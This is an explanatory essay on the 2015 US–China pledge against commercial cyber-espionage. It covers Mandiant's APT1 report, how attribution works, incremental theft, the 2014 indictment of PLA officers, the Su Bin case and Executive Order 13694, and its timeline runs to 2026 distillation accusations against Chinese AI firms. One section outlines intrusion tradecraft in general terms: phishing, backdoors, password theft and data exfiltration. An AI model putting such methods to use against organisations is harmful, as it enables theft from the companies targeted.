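# The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial cyber-espionage and what it implies for the theft of AI technology

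## What is commercial cyber-espionage, and who was accused of it?

On 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, Chinese president Xi Jinping joined Barack Obama in announcing that neither of their governments would hack companies to give other companies an edge. This commitment (the "2015 pledge") is one sentence in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015). The two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the use of hacking to steal intellectual property, such as trade secrets and private business data, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to firms or industries.

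That last phrase separates commercial cyber-espionage, which is hacking to take a company's secrets so that competing firms benefit, from security espionage, which is spying for military, diplomatic or intelligence purposes. The pledge does not forbid security espionage. The distinction came from the United States. Washington treated commercial theft as unacceptable and security espionage as acceptable, writes Burke (2021) in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, and no Chinese leader had recognised the difference before Xi did so that September. Eric Holder, Obama's attorney general, had drawn the same line a year earlier. "All nations are involved in intelligence gathering," he said, in remarks reproduced in eWEEK's *Justice Department Charges Chinese Military Officers With Hacking*, but he objected to using intelligence tools for commercial gain. Obama maintained that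 the United States does not do this, according to the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

A case from the nuclear industry shows what the Americans meant by commercial cyber-espionage. In 2010 Westinghouse, an American reactor maker, was building four power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company over terms that included technology transfers. That year, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, an officer of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) stole the specifications for the plants' pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing, along with emails of the executives handling the relationship. A negotiator with both would have had less technology left to bargain for and a good idea of what the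 other side was thinking. The hackers also allegedly stole non-technical secrets from SolarWorld, a solar-panel maker, taking its cash-flow figures, production costs and lawyers' advice on a trade dispute.

The clearest example of security espionage came in the same year as the pledge. Hackers broke into the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, and accessed the fingerprints of 5.6 million federal employees, as The Washington Times (2015) reported. The obvious use of those fingerprints is to identify officials and agents, not to help a company compete.

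Some thefts could be either commercial or national-security espionage. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, describes a group that broke into a US software firm in December 2012, returned in 2014 to package data on navigation projects, and came back in early 2016 to look at files on the same work. Navigation software is useful to both warships and cargo ships. FireEye's analysts thought it difficult to say definitively which kind of espionage this was without knowing who ended up using the data, which victims rarely learn. Whether the two kinds can be told apart in practice later became a point of dispute about the pledge.

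### How an intrusion works

Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in, describes the method in detail in *APT1* (2013). Security firms use "APT", short for "advanced persistent threat", to label a set of intrusions that they attribute to one skilled team. Mandiant gave the name APT1 to a team it had found in the networks of 141 organisations.

An intrusion usually starts with an email from someone posing as a colleague or an executive, with a malicious file attached or linked. In April 2012 the group emailed Mandiant's own staff about a press release, using a free webmail account in the name of the firm's chief executive, but nobody clicked. In another case, a recipient wrote back that the message might not be genuine, and the group replied within 20 minutes, "It's legit."

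Opening the file installs a backdoor, a program that lets the intruder send commands to the computer from outside. The backdoor connects out to a server the intruder controls, because firewalls are better at stopping malicious software from connecting in than from connecting out. With this foothold, the intruder copies the scrambled passwords stored on the machine and either cracks them or uses them as they are to log in as a real employee. The Justice Department alleges that in 2012 a single officer got the credentials of virtually the whole workforce at Allegheny Technologies, a metals company.

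An intruder who has real passwords is hard to spot, because moving from machine to machine looks much like a system administrator's daily work. The intruder plants more backdoors along the way in case someone finds the first, then packs interesting files into password-protected archives, splits the large archives into pieces and sends them out.

APT1 kept its access for an average of 356 days among the 91 victims for which Mandiant could date both the start and the end. The longest stay was at least four years and ten months. The group stole 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months. Usually, though, nobody could tell how much it had taken, because it deleted its archives after sending them and few companies had monitoring that recorded the transfer.

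This is why FireEye counts network compromises rather than thefts. A network compromise is a successful remote entry into a victim's network, whether or not anyone knows that data was taken. In the spring of 2016, for example, FireEye watched three groups break into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them. All four cases count as compromises, although FireEye saw no data theft in any of them.

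### How investigators decide who did it

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and for whom. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) gives three possible answers: a machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. He describes a hypothetical case in which all three differ. An attack on a Pentagon computer in San Francisco comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas. The man controlling her computer is in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who mentioned that a Pentagon facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

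Technical traces might lead investigators from San Francisco through Arkansas to Greece, but they would not prove who was typing, since anyone can use a stolen login. Whether a remark over dinner is enough to hold Russia responsible is partly a legal and political question, and better computer records would not settle it.

The APT1 investigation worked the same way. Over two years, Mandiant recorded 1,905 logins by the group's operators to the relay machines they used to disguise their origin. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were Chinese, mostly in Shanghai. The keyboard was set to simplified Chinese in 97 per cent of the sessions. Some of the addresses appeared to serve the Pudong district, where Unit 61398, a PLA signals unit, has its headquarters. The only other explanation Mandiant could think of was that somebody had impersonated Shanghai hackers for years without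 making a mistake.

That is strong evidence about the intruders' location and language, but weaker evidence about who gave the orders. Mandiant also said it had no direct evidence of who received the stolen files, which determines whether an intrusion is commercial. The 2014 US indictment went further and named five officers of the unit. But an indictment is an accusation, and eWEEK observed at the time that it was unclear how the five would ever come before a court.

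Attribution is a judgment of probability. FireEye says that its analysts never get a "smoking gun" and instead combine clues from the malware's language settings, the operators' working hours, tools that recur across break-ins, and the choice of victims. A careful intruder could fake some of these. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, add that uncertainty tends to grow as the questions move from the technical (how did they get in?) to the political (who wanted this, and why?). Governments therefore state how confident they are in an attribution. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) uses the phrase "with a high degree of confidence" for one large Chinese operation.

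Governments sometimes decline to say publicly who they believe carried out a breach. When Obama and Xi met, American intelligence agencies had already blamed China for the personnel-office breach, but the administration had not formally named China.

### The Chinese actors

The best-documented hackers in the years before the pledge were soldiers. The Justice Department charged three officers of Unit 61398 with breaking into American organisations and two others with supporting the intrusions, for instance by managing the internet domains the hackers used. Prosecutors say that between 2006 and at least 2009, the army unit also assigned an officer to do programming for a Chinese state-owned company, including work on a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. China rejected such accusations throughout. When Mandiant's report came out, a foreign ministry spokesman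 called its claims unfounded and unprofessional.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, appears more often in later cases. In 2021 the White House blamed hackers affiliated with the MSS for exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into tens of thousands of computers and networks worldwide. It also accused contract hackers with a history of working for the ministry of running ransomware and extortion schemes for their own profit.

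Contractors can be ordinary-looking companies. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks*, a notice of March 2025, describes one called i-Soon that had worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. Its victims were mostly dissidents, religious groups, news media and governments, so most of what the notice describes is closer to security espionage than to commercial espionage. Freelancers work around such firms, stealing data first and then looking for a buyer. One of them, Yin KeCheng, told an associate in 2013 that he hoped to sell enough American military data to buy a car. The FBI thinks this market gives Beijing "plausible deniability", which is useful to a government that has promised not to "knowingly support" theft.

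It was unclear how much of this the state directed. Speaking for FireEye three months before the pledge, Weedon (2015) said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the company was watching more than 20 China-based groups with different sponsors and different degrees of state support. Some members moonlighted for money. But the groups' targets followed the industries singled out in China's five-year plan, and she inferred that sponsors were assigning work, formally or informally. A year later FireEye was reviewing 72 suspected groups and doubted that the state directed or supported them all to the same extent. It listed government and military units, contractors, criminals and "patriotic hackers", volunteers whose attacks during a territorial dispute can look exactly like the government's.

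A group here means a cluster of similar intrusions. FireEye's analysts often find that the same people are behind two clusters, so neither figure is a count of organisations.

### Thin slices

The worry was the combined effect of losses that were not national emergencies on their own, such as the theft of pipe drawings from one company and a list of passwords from another. By Mandiant's count, APT1 broke into the networks of 17 new victims in ten industries in January 2011 alone, while it kept stealing from older ones. This is called incremental theft, in which many separate thefts are each too small to provoke a strong response but may together matter a great deal.

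A theft is too small to prompt retaliation if it falls below the response threshold, the level of harm at which a government judges retaliation worthwhile. The United States could lose trade or diplomatic cooperation by retaliating against China, so the threshold for any one theft was bound to be high. Companies have a similar threshold for investigating breaches. Rid and Buchanan note that a firm that sees no obvious damage may ignore a breach, or tighten its defences without paying for an expensive inquiry into the source. The government doesn't count thefts that nobody investigates, so it underestimates the total.

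The thefts are often compared to salami tactics, the practice of taking something in slices so thin that no single slice is worth a fight. The comparison describes the victim's predicament well, but it may overstate how coordinated the thieves were, because it implies that someone kept each theft small on purpose. Soldiers, contractors and freelancers working for different customers could have produced the same pattern without anyone managing the total. Weedon's evidence suggests that somebody was choosing the industries, but it does not show that anybody was keeping the thefts small to stay below the threshold for an American response.

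### Timeline, 2010–2026

- 2010: A PLA officer steals Westinghouse's pipe designs, according to the indictment that the Justice Department brought four years later.
- 19 February 2013: Mandiant publishes its report on APT1. Mcwhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, announces evidence of economic espionage against 141 victims since 2006.
- 19 May 2014: The United States charges five officers of Unit 61398, its first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking.
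- 1 April 2015: Obama signs an order that allows sanctions on people and organisations behind serious cyber attacks, including the theft of trade secrets.
- 25 September 2015: Obama and Xi announce the pledge.
- November 2015: The leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, adopt almost the same wording at Antalya in Turkey, as Burke recounts.
- 19 July 2021: The United States blames MSS-affiliated hackers for the Microsoft Exchange intrusions and announces charges against four MSS hackers. The European Union, the United Kingdom and NATO join in criticising China.
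- 5 March 2025: The Justice Department announces charges against 12 Chinese nationals, among them i-Soon employees, freelancers and two police officers.
- February 2026: Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of putting 16 million exchanges through its Claude model from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI tells members of a House committee that DeepSeek is trying to "distill" American models, that is, to train its own on their outputs. Defense One (2026) reports both accusations.
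- 22–23 April 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances a bill to identify and sanction those responsible for such extraction, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) relates. The next day a White House memorandum accuses entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).
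- September 2026: Three US agencies name six Chinese AI companies, and judge that they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

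## Why did the United States tolerate the theft for so long?

APT1 was breaking into companies by 2006, but the United States did not charge any foreign state's hackers until May 2014. Senior officials already knew about the hacking well before then. In the autumn of 2011, Dmitri Alperovitch, a security researcher who had uncovered two large hacking campaigns against American companies, went to the White House to warn half a dozen of them. "The most surprising thing to me was the lack of surprise," he said in *Chinese Hacking Steals Billions; U.S. Businesses Turn A Blind Eye* (Sullivan and Schuknecht, 2019). When he asked why they weren't doing more, the officials answered that they had "a multifaceted relationship with China" and that some of the hacked companies still wanted to do business there.

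### Victims who kept quiet

David Hickton became the chief federal prosecutor for western Pennsylvania in 2010 and soon received many calls from companies that suspected Chinese intruders in their systems. His investigators could watch the officers of Unit 61398 break into American networks, stop for an hour at lunchtime in Shanghai and start again in the afternoon. But when Hickton asked the victims to take part in a case, they refused, because they had too much money at stake in China and their shareholders might sue. Five companies and a steelworkers' union eventually agreed, mostly, he says, because he had grown up in Pittsburgh and gone to school with many of the managers. He believes he could have included hundreds or even thousands more victims.

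It made sense for each company to stay silent, because a company that complained would face China's retaliation alone, while its competitors would share the benefits of any crackdown. Zucker points out in *US and China Reach Historic "Cyber Arms Control Agreement"* that China could shut the company out of the Chinese market, and that a lawsuit might force the company to reveal things that alarmed its customers. She adds that many firms saw theft as part of the "cost of doing business" in China.

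Some companies wanted the government to act, provided nobody could trace the request to them. Michael Wessel, who sits on a commission that advises Congress about China, told Sullivan and Schuknecht that businesses started coming to him with complaints around 2006, hoping the administration would "come in hard without anyone's fingerprints being on the reasoning behind it". In his view, the government could have brought criminal cases, imposed sanctions or used World Trade Organization rules if a company had let it. But Wendy Cutler, a veteran American trade negotiator, remembers businesses opposing "any strong action".

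These are recollections from 2019, and officials explaining their own inaction have a reason to blame companies, but evidence from the time supports their account. In a 2013 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 26 per cent of respondents said somebody had stolen business data from their computers, according to WYSU (2013). But very few victims had named themselves publicly by then. Six years later, none of the dozens of victims that Sullivan and Schuknecht's colleagues contacted would speak on the record.

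Other victims stayed silent because they did not know they had been breached. According to Weedon, only 31 per cent of breached organisations in 2014 discovered the intrusion themselves, and intruders had typically been inside for 205 days before anybody found them. One organisation had missed a breach for more than eight years.

### What held officials back

Officials often knew more than they could say in public. According to FireEye, when Mandiant exposed APT1 in February 2013, the chairman of the House intelligence committee said the findings matched what his committee had been seeing "for some time". Intelligence agencies have a good reason for such secrecy, since intruders change their tools when they learn how they are being tracked. But because of it, voters and company boards couldn't judge the scale of the problem. Hickton now calls the secrecy "a terrible mistake".

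Officials also could not easily put a price on the losses. Weedon called the value of the stolen data "virtually unquantifiable", and a case from Mandiant's report shows why. In 2008 APT1 entered the network of a company in a wholesale industry. Over the next two and a half years it took an unknown number of files and repeatedly read the email of executives, including the chief executive and the top lawyer. In the same period, news organisations reported that China had negotiated a double-digit percentage cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant conceded that the timing might be a coincidence. The theft may have been worth a great deal to the buyers if the emails revealed the company's lowest acceptable price, but much less if China would have got the discount anyway.

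Officials had to weigh this uncertain loss against the known harm of a quarrel with China. Obama's national security adviser, Tom Donilon (2013), said in *The United States and the Asia-Pacific in 2013* that few of the world's problems could be addressed "without China at the table". He had North Korea in mind, among other things. A week earlier, the UN Security Council, where China has a veto, had approved new sanctions on the country. Evan Medeiros, then a China specialist on Obama's staff, also lists Iran, the economy and climate change among the priorities of the time. He denies that the administration deliberately ignored the theft, but he told Sullivan and Schuknecht that he wished it had spent more time finding "creative ways to punish" China.

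It also wasn't clear whose job it was to punish the theft. In the autumn of 2014, Robert Spalding, an Air Force general, read a confidential briefing about almost a dozen high-tech companies whose product designs the Chinese government had stolen. He took the problem to the departments of Commerce, the Treasury and State and to the trade representative's office. Senior officials told him it was terrible but "not my problem". The Justice Department had already brought its first case by then, and the other agencies were probably no more eager to act before it did.

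### A threshold that no single theft reaches

A government can end up doing nothing even when its officials reason carefully. Suppose, using invented numbers, one country's hackers carry out 200 intrusions over several years, and each costs the United States $20 million. A response strong enough to hurt that country, such as broad sanctions, would cost the United States $1 billion in lost trade and cooperation.

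If 200 intrusions each cause a $20 million loss and a response costs $1 billion, an official who judges each intrusion separately will never respond, because the response costs fifty times as much as any one theft. The country then loses $4 billion, four times what the response would have cost.

Now suppose the official treats the 200 intrusions as one campaign. The thefts are the same as before, but the comparison is now between $4 billion and $1 billion, and responding looks well worth the cost. The first calculation mistakenly counted only the current theft, when punishing one intrusion might also prevent later ones.

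Everything then depends on how many it prevents. The table assumes that the government responds at the outset.

| Share of the 200 intrusions prevented | Loss avoided | Result after paying $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | $4 billion | $3 billion gained |
| Half | $2 billion | $1 billion gained |
| A quarter | $1 billion | No gain or loss |
| A tenth | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion lost |
| None | Nothing | $1 billion lost |

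If the response deters nothing, the country still loses the $4 billion and wastes another $1 billion, so doing nothing would have been better. Before 2014, nobody in Washington could be confident where in this table a real response would fall, because the United States had never charged a foreign state's hackers.

The argument for acting can fail in other ways. The other country may retaliate so hard that the response costs more than $4 billion. The loss per theft may be $5 million rather than $20 million, in which case deterring every theft would only break even. Investigators may be able to tie only 40 of the intrusions to the same government, and those losses would total $800 million, less than the cost of responding.

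Waiting for better evidence also reduces what a response can achieve, because it cannot recover what the hackers have already taken. After the 150th intrusion, only $1 billion of future losses is left to prevent, and even a perfect response no longer produces a net gain. A government that acts only once the pattern is undeniable may have waited too long, unless the hackers would otherwise have continued well beyond 200 intrusions.

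### Google breaks the silence

One victim, Google, did go public early. In *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post of 12 January, the company announced that it had detected an attack from China in mid-December and that the intruders had stolen some of its intellectual property. The same campaign, which security researchers call Operation Aurora, targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google also had evidence that the hackers wanted to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, so this was not purely commercial cyber-espionage. Mandiant attributes the campaign to a different group from APT1.

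Sullivan and Schuknecht put the number of other American victims at 34, most of which have never come forward. A former Google official told them that the company had wanted to name all the victims, but its lawyers talked it out of doing so. When Google called one victim, it learned that the firm had been following the intruders for months. According to Alperovitch, who helped investigate the attack, American officials did not even publicly agree with Google about who was responsible.

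James McGregor, a former chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thinks all 35 companies should have held a joint press conference. That might have worked, since China would have found it harder to punish 35 large companies than one. But the first company to agree would have had to trust the others to turn up.

### The APT1 report

In January 2010, the month of Google's announcement, Mandiant said publicly that the Chinese government might have authorised the intrusions the firm was seeing, but that nobody could tell how deeply the government was involved. Mandiant had changed its position by February 2013.

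Besides the login records from Shanghai, Mandiant found public traces of Unit 61398 in online forums, CVs and academic papers. The unit recruited people trained in computer security and required good English. It had a 12-storey building in Pudong that Mandiant estimated could hold about 2,000 people. Mandiant also found an internal memo online from China Telecom, a state-owned company. In it, staff recommended giving the unit fibre-optic connections at the price the military had suggested, because national defence was important. They also identified the unit as part of the army department that handles signals intelligence.

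Mandiant then compared the unit with the hackers. One operator, who used the nickname "SuperHard", had given his location as Pudong, and another had registered email accounts with a Shanghai phone number. About 87 per cent of the victims had their headquarters in countries where English is the native language, which fitted the unit's recruitment of English speakers. The group ran more than 1,000 servers, too many for a few amateurs. No single piece of this evidence would prove much, but the hackers and the unit matched in location, language, skills and probable size.

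The 141 victims came from 20 industries, and 115 of them were in the United States. Mandiant estimated that the group had stolen hundreds of terabytes, extrapolating from the range of victims and the volume taken from one of them. It recorded more new victims each year, but warned that its own growth might explain some of the rise.

The chairwoman of the Senate intelligence committee called the security firm's findings "essentially correct". Her assessment matters because security firms profit when people worry about hackers, so some suspicion of their claims is reasonable. The report also used only unclassified evidence, so officials could discuss it without revealing their own sources.

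The main effect of Mandiant's report was to make it much harder to treat the break-ins as unrelated crimes, because it grouped 141 of them under one name and tied them to one army unit. This was a large part of why Mandiant published it. The firm argued that without a clear link to China, observers could always dismiss the intrusions as uncoordinated or purely criminal. It expected the unit to respond by changing its methods and becoming harder to track, and it also expected reprisals against itself.

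### Protests without penalties

American officials objected to the theft before the 2015 agreement, so "tolerated" is too strong a word if it means that nobody in Washington complained. *Sizing Each Other Up at Sunnylands* (Glaser, 2013) records that American and Chinese officials began a regular security dialogue in 2011, and that hacking was one of only two subjects on its agenda in the first two years. In early 2013 senior Americans complained to China in private and then in public. Donilon's speech on 11 March was the first in which a White House official openly linked China to the problem. He said that the world "cannot afford to tolerate such activity from any country" and asked Beijing to recognise how serious the theft was, to investigate and stop it, and to discuss rules for behaviour online.

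He attached no deadline or penalty to any of this. In the same speech he announced sanctions on a North Korean bank.

The two governments set up a working group on cyber security in April, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*. In June Obama met Xi for two days at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and apparently showed him specific evidence of theft from American companies. Donilon told reporters afterwards that Obama had called the issue "really key to the future of U.S.-China economic relations", according to American Forces Press Service's *Obama, Xi Agree North Korea Must Denuclearize* (2013). Obama was milder in public, saying that hacking and theft were not unique to relations with China and that the culprits often did not work for any state. Xi replied that China was itself a victim of cyber attacks, according to the transcript in the White House's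 *Remarks by President Obama and President Xi Jinping*.

The talks made some progress that summer when China accepted, in a UN group of experts, that existing international law applies in cyberspace, which it had previously opposed, as Arms Control Today (2013) reported. But that law covered armed conflict and state responsibility, and did not settle whether a state may steal trade secrets. The US–China working group first met on 8 July, and the Americans raised the theft there too. The Council on Foreign Relations expected progress on the theft to be "extremely slow", if there was any.

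The United States tolerated the theft in the narrow sense that it objected for years but imposed no serious penalties.

### Snowden's disclosures

Days before the Sunnylands meeting, *The Guardian* began publishing documents about American surveillance leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A reporter at the summit asked Obama whether the revelations undermined his position on Chinese hacking. He answered that surveillance programmes were different from theft.

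This soon became harder to argue. Snowden, hiding in Hong Kong, told Lam (2013) that the United States had been hacking computers in the city and on the Chinese mainland for years (*US spy net targets Hong Kong, Edward Snowden reveals to SCMP*). He also claimed that the NSA had broken into major Chinese telephone companies to read text messages (South China Morning Post, *Snowden reveals more US cyberspying details*). Other alleged targets were Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Hong Kong headquarters of Pacnet, which owned undersea cables.

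Some of these targets were businesses, so the Americans could no longer base their case on who the victims were. They had to rely on the distinction between commercial and security espionage, which Obama illustrated on television with the example of a Chinese military hacker breaking into Apple to get the plans for its latest product. American officials described the two activities as "apples and oranges". But China did not accept the distinction. In Glaser's reading, Chinese officials seemed to think that both kinds of information were legitimate targets if their owners failed to protect them. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman accused Washington of "double standards".

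Commentators disagreed about how much Snowden had exposed. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore argued that leaks made it "easier for U.S. adversaries to justify their own" behaviour, in an essay excerpted in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013). A reply quoted in Crooked Timber's *More on US hypocrisy* objected that the United States had never denied spying and that most experts already assumed it hacked China. The reply is right that there was little hypocrisy in the strict sense, since Washington's complaint concerned commercial theft. But Washington also had to persuade the public and other governments, most of whom were less familiar with the distinction between commercial theft and other espionage. FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, judged that exposing APT1 had given the government momentum against Beijing, and that Snowden's disclosures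 quickly dissipated it.

Snowden himself also became a source of dispute. Hong Kong let him leave for Russia on 23 June, despite American requests to hold him. The White House said that when Obama met China's envoys in July, he raised both the theft of trade secrets and his disappointment over Snowden.

The first indictment came eleven months after the Sunnylands summit. It might have come sooner without the Snowden leaks, but those began in June 2013 and cannot explain why there was no indictment in the years before. Hickton was already looking for companies willing to be named during that time.

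## What made Washington act in 2014 and 2015?

On 1 May 2014 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking six American organisations, and Eric Holder announced the charges on 19 May. In *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, Anderson (2014) said the FBI went to court because diplomacy and public exposure had "failed to curtail these activities". Sixteen months later Obama was openly threatening to penalise China over the theft.

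### The charges against five officers

The Justice Department listed 31 counts: 23 for computer hacking, six for identity theft, one for economic espionage and one for theft of trade secrets. The victims were Westinghouse, SolarWorld's American subsidiaries, Allegheny Technologies, U.S. Steel, the aluminium maker Alcoa and the United Steelworkers union.

The hacking threatened Westinghouse's control over how its technology was used and its position in negotiations. Its 2007 contracts gave its Chinese partner some reactor technology but barred the partner from using it in competing plants abroad or for military purposes, according to the indictment, the U.S. District Court's *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014). Stolen pipe designs would carry no such restrictions. In late 2010 the two companies were negotiating over more plants, and Westinghouse hoped to sign a deal during a Chinese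 state visit in January. Prosecutors allege that one of the officers, Sun Kailiang, stole Westinghouse executives' emails on 30 December, 3 January and 5 January. Many of these emails discussed how Westinghouse planned to reach an agreement and whether its partner might one day compete with it. Between 2010 and 2012 the hackers took at least 1.4 gigabytes of data, equivalent to about 700,000 pages.

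SolarWorld was leading a legal case for American duties on Chinese solar products. Hackers first broke in on 3 May 2012, about two weeks before an expected ruling, and broke in at least twelve more times by late September. They took the chief financial officer's spreadsheets, which a competitor could have used to work out how long SolarWorld could survive a financial shock, and details of its production costs, which would have helped the competitor undercut it. They also took confidential answers that SolarWorld had prepared for the Commerce Department, which the Chinese companies in the case had no right to see.

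The dates of the intrusions help explain why prosecutors chose these victims. An officer targeted Alcoa's managers about three weeks after the company announced a partnership with a Chinese state-owned firm. Another stole Allegheny's passwords the day after a board meeting of its joint venture in Shanghai, and took the union's emails around the day that Obama called for action against Chinese trade practices. A military motive is hard to reconcile with this timing. In *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*, Holder concluded that the hacking had apparently served only to help state-owned companies and other Chinese interests.

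If prosecutors had focused on stolen weapons designs, China could have answered that every country spies on its rivals' weapons. The blog emptywheel noted that the companies in the indictment were less sensitive than some of Mandiant's other clients. But Hickton could only use victims who agreed to take part, so the choice was not entirely up to the prosecutors.

Even these cases did not fall neatly on one side of the American distinction. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department official, pointed out in *Why Did DOJ Indict the Chinese Military Officers?* (2014) that some of the alleged spying concerned trade disputes and sounded a lot like what the United States does to foreign firms. He also doubted that many other countries accepted the distinction.

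China responded within hours. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), the spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Qin Gang, said the Americans had "deliberately fabricated" the facts and demanded that they withdraw the indictment. He denied that the Chinese military had ever taken part in the theft of trade secrets, and accused the United States of spying on foreign leaders, companies and universities. Tandon's *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014) reported that the ministry also summoned the American ambassador. China then suspended the working group on cyber security, where the two governments could discuss the theft. The group had held its first meeting only ten months before.

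### Was the indictment pointless?

The next morning, Goldsmith set out the case against the indictment. The officers would never appear in an American court, and charges alone were unlikely to slow the theft, so the indictment might only show how little Washington could do. China might also charge American officials in return. The officers' absence did spare prosecutors a trial in which they would have trouble proving the details without revealing how the United States spies on the Chinese government.

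The fear of retaliation was reasonable. In *Persistent Enforcement*, a study of American charges against foreign state hackers, Hinck and Maurer (2020) mention American hackers who worried about facing a court in Beijing. But they also note that none of America's adversaries had yet charged US officials. Their figures support the complaint that defendants rarely appeared in court, since police had arrested only 6 per cent of the people in their data.

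Goldsmith defended the indictment by arguing that the harm it could do to relations with China made it a credible warning. Complaining to China had done the United States almost no harm, so China had little reason to expect anything worse to follow. The indictment predictably angered China and put cooperation at risk. By going ahead anyway, the administration showed that it might accept greater harm later. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, called it a risky course but said that "prior to this we were in stasis".

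Goldsmith called this reading charitable and did not expect it to prove correct. The signal would work only if the government kept raising the pressure until China lost more from the theft than it gained. He thought that would harm too many American interests. The administration may also have just wanted to get American companies "off its back" and not intended to go further.

### Su Bin

A few weeks after the indictment, police in Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who lived there. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why China hacks the world* dates the arrest to 28 June 2014, while American prosecutors put it in July. Su owned a company that had a handful of employees and specialised in aircraft cable harnesses, according to the US Air Force historian Kidwell in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*.

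According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack*, Su admitted that from 2008 to 2014 he emailed two hackers in China to tell them which people, companies and technologies to target. One of the hackers would break in and send back a list of the files he could reach. Su picked out the ones worth stealing and later translated some of them into Chinese. The men also wrote reports for a department of the PLA's General Staff on what they had taken and what it was worth. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* identifies the two hackers as Chinese military officers.

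Segal's *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next* reports that the hackers took about 630,000 files from Boeing on the C-17, a military transport aircraft, along with data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Most of the theft looks like security espionage. But Su wanted to sell the data, and the hackers assured him that it would give his company an edge as well as help China modernise its armed forces. He warned them not to expect much money because aviation companies were stingy. Segal could not tell whether the officers were following orders or freelancing.

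Unlike the five officers, Su was within reach of the police. He stopped fighting extradition in February 2016, pleaded guilty the next month and received a 46-month sentence. His plea came after the 2015 pledge, but his arrest may have influenced it. John Carlin ran the Justice Department's national security division during both cases. In a later book, quoted by Hinck and Maurer, he and Garrett Graff wrote that Su's case had "a large impact on Chinese thinking", although the public hardly noticed it.

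Carlin had a personal stake in believing that, but China's behaviour gives his claim some support. In 2014 the Chinese authorities detained Kevin and Julia Garratt, a Canadian couple who ran a café in Dandong, near the North Korean border, and accused them of spying. *A Chinese spy and the Canadians arrested for spying in Dandong* (The China Project, 2018), which drew on an investigation by *Wired*, describes the charges as retribution for Su's arrest. Americans had worried for years that China would retaliate against them if they acted, but in this case it retaliated against two Canadians.

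### Sanctions on companies that use stolen secrets

In the indictment, prosecutors did not name or charge the Chinese state-owned companies. On 1 April 2015, *Executive Order 13694* (Obama, 2015) gave the Treasury a way to punish companies like these. It authorised the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state, to freeze the American property of foreigners involved in serious cyber attacks. Americans may not do business with anyone sanctioned under the order, and sanctioned people may not enter the country.

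The order covers hackers who steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, those who direct or help them, and anyone who attacks critical infrastructure or disrupts major computer networks. It also covers a company abroad that receives or uses trade secrets it knows were stolen by hacking, even if the company neither did the hacking nor asked anyone else to do it. The White House gave the example of a corporation that "knowingly profits from stolen trade secrets".

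Suppose a Chinese company had knowingly built a reactor from Westinghouse's stolen pipe designs. Indicting the officer who took them would have restricted his travel without penalizing the company. Sanctions could have cut the company off from American customers and foreign banks. Zachary Goldman, a former Treasury adviser, explained in the Washington Post's *U.S. developing sanctions against China over cyberthefts* (2015) that most large banks refuse to deal with anyone under American sanctions. He said that large, global companies on the sanctions list "will effectively be put out of business".

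Prosecutors can charge companies too, and by 2015 the Justice Department was gathering evidence for possible cases. But prosecutors have to persuade a grand jury and be ready to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt at a public trial. Under the order, a decision by the Treasury secretary is enough, and the government can keep more of its classified evidence secret. It also does not have to warn the company, because a company that was warned could move its money out of reach in moments.

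The weak point of this approach was proving that a company knew the information it had obtained was stolen. A company could say that it had bought drawings from a consultant and asked no questions. The Treasury could still act on secret intelligence, but sceptics in other countries would want to see it.

The order also requires a "significant threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, but a theft need only have "materially contributed to" that threat. This seems to let the government punish a small theft, such as one set of pipe drawings, as part of a larger total. Requiring each theft to pose a significant threat by itself would bring back the problem of incremental theft.

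### The personnel-office breach

The breach of the Office of Personnel Management, which the government discovered in 2015, exposed records on more than 22 million people, including current and former government employees and their relatives. This was far more alarming than the theft of a solar company's price list, but American officials judged that the breach served traditional intelligence purposes.

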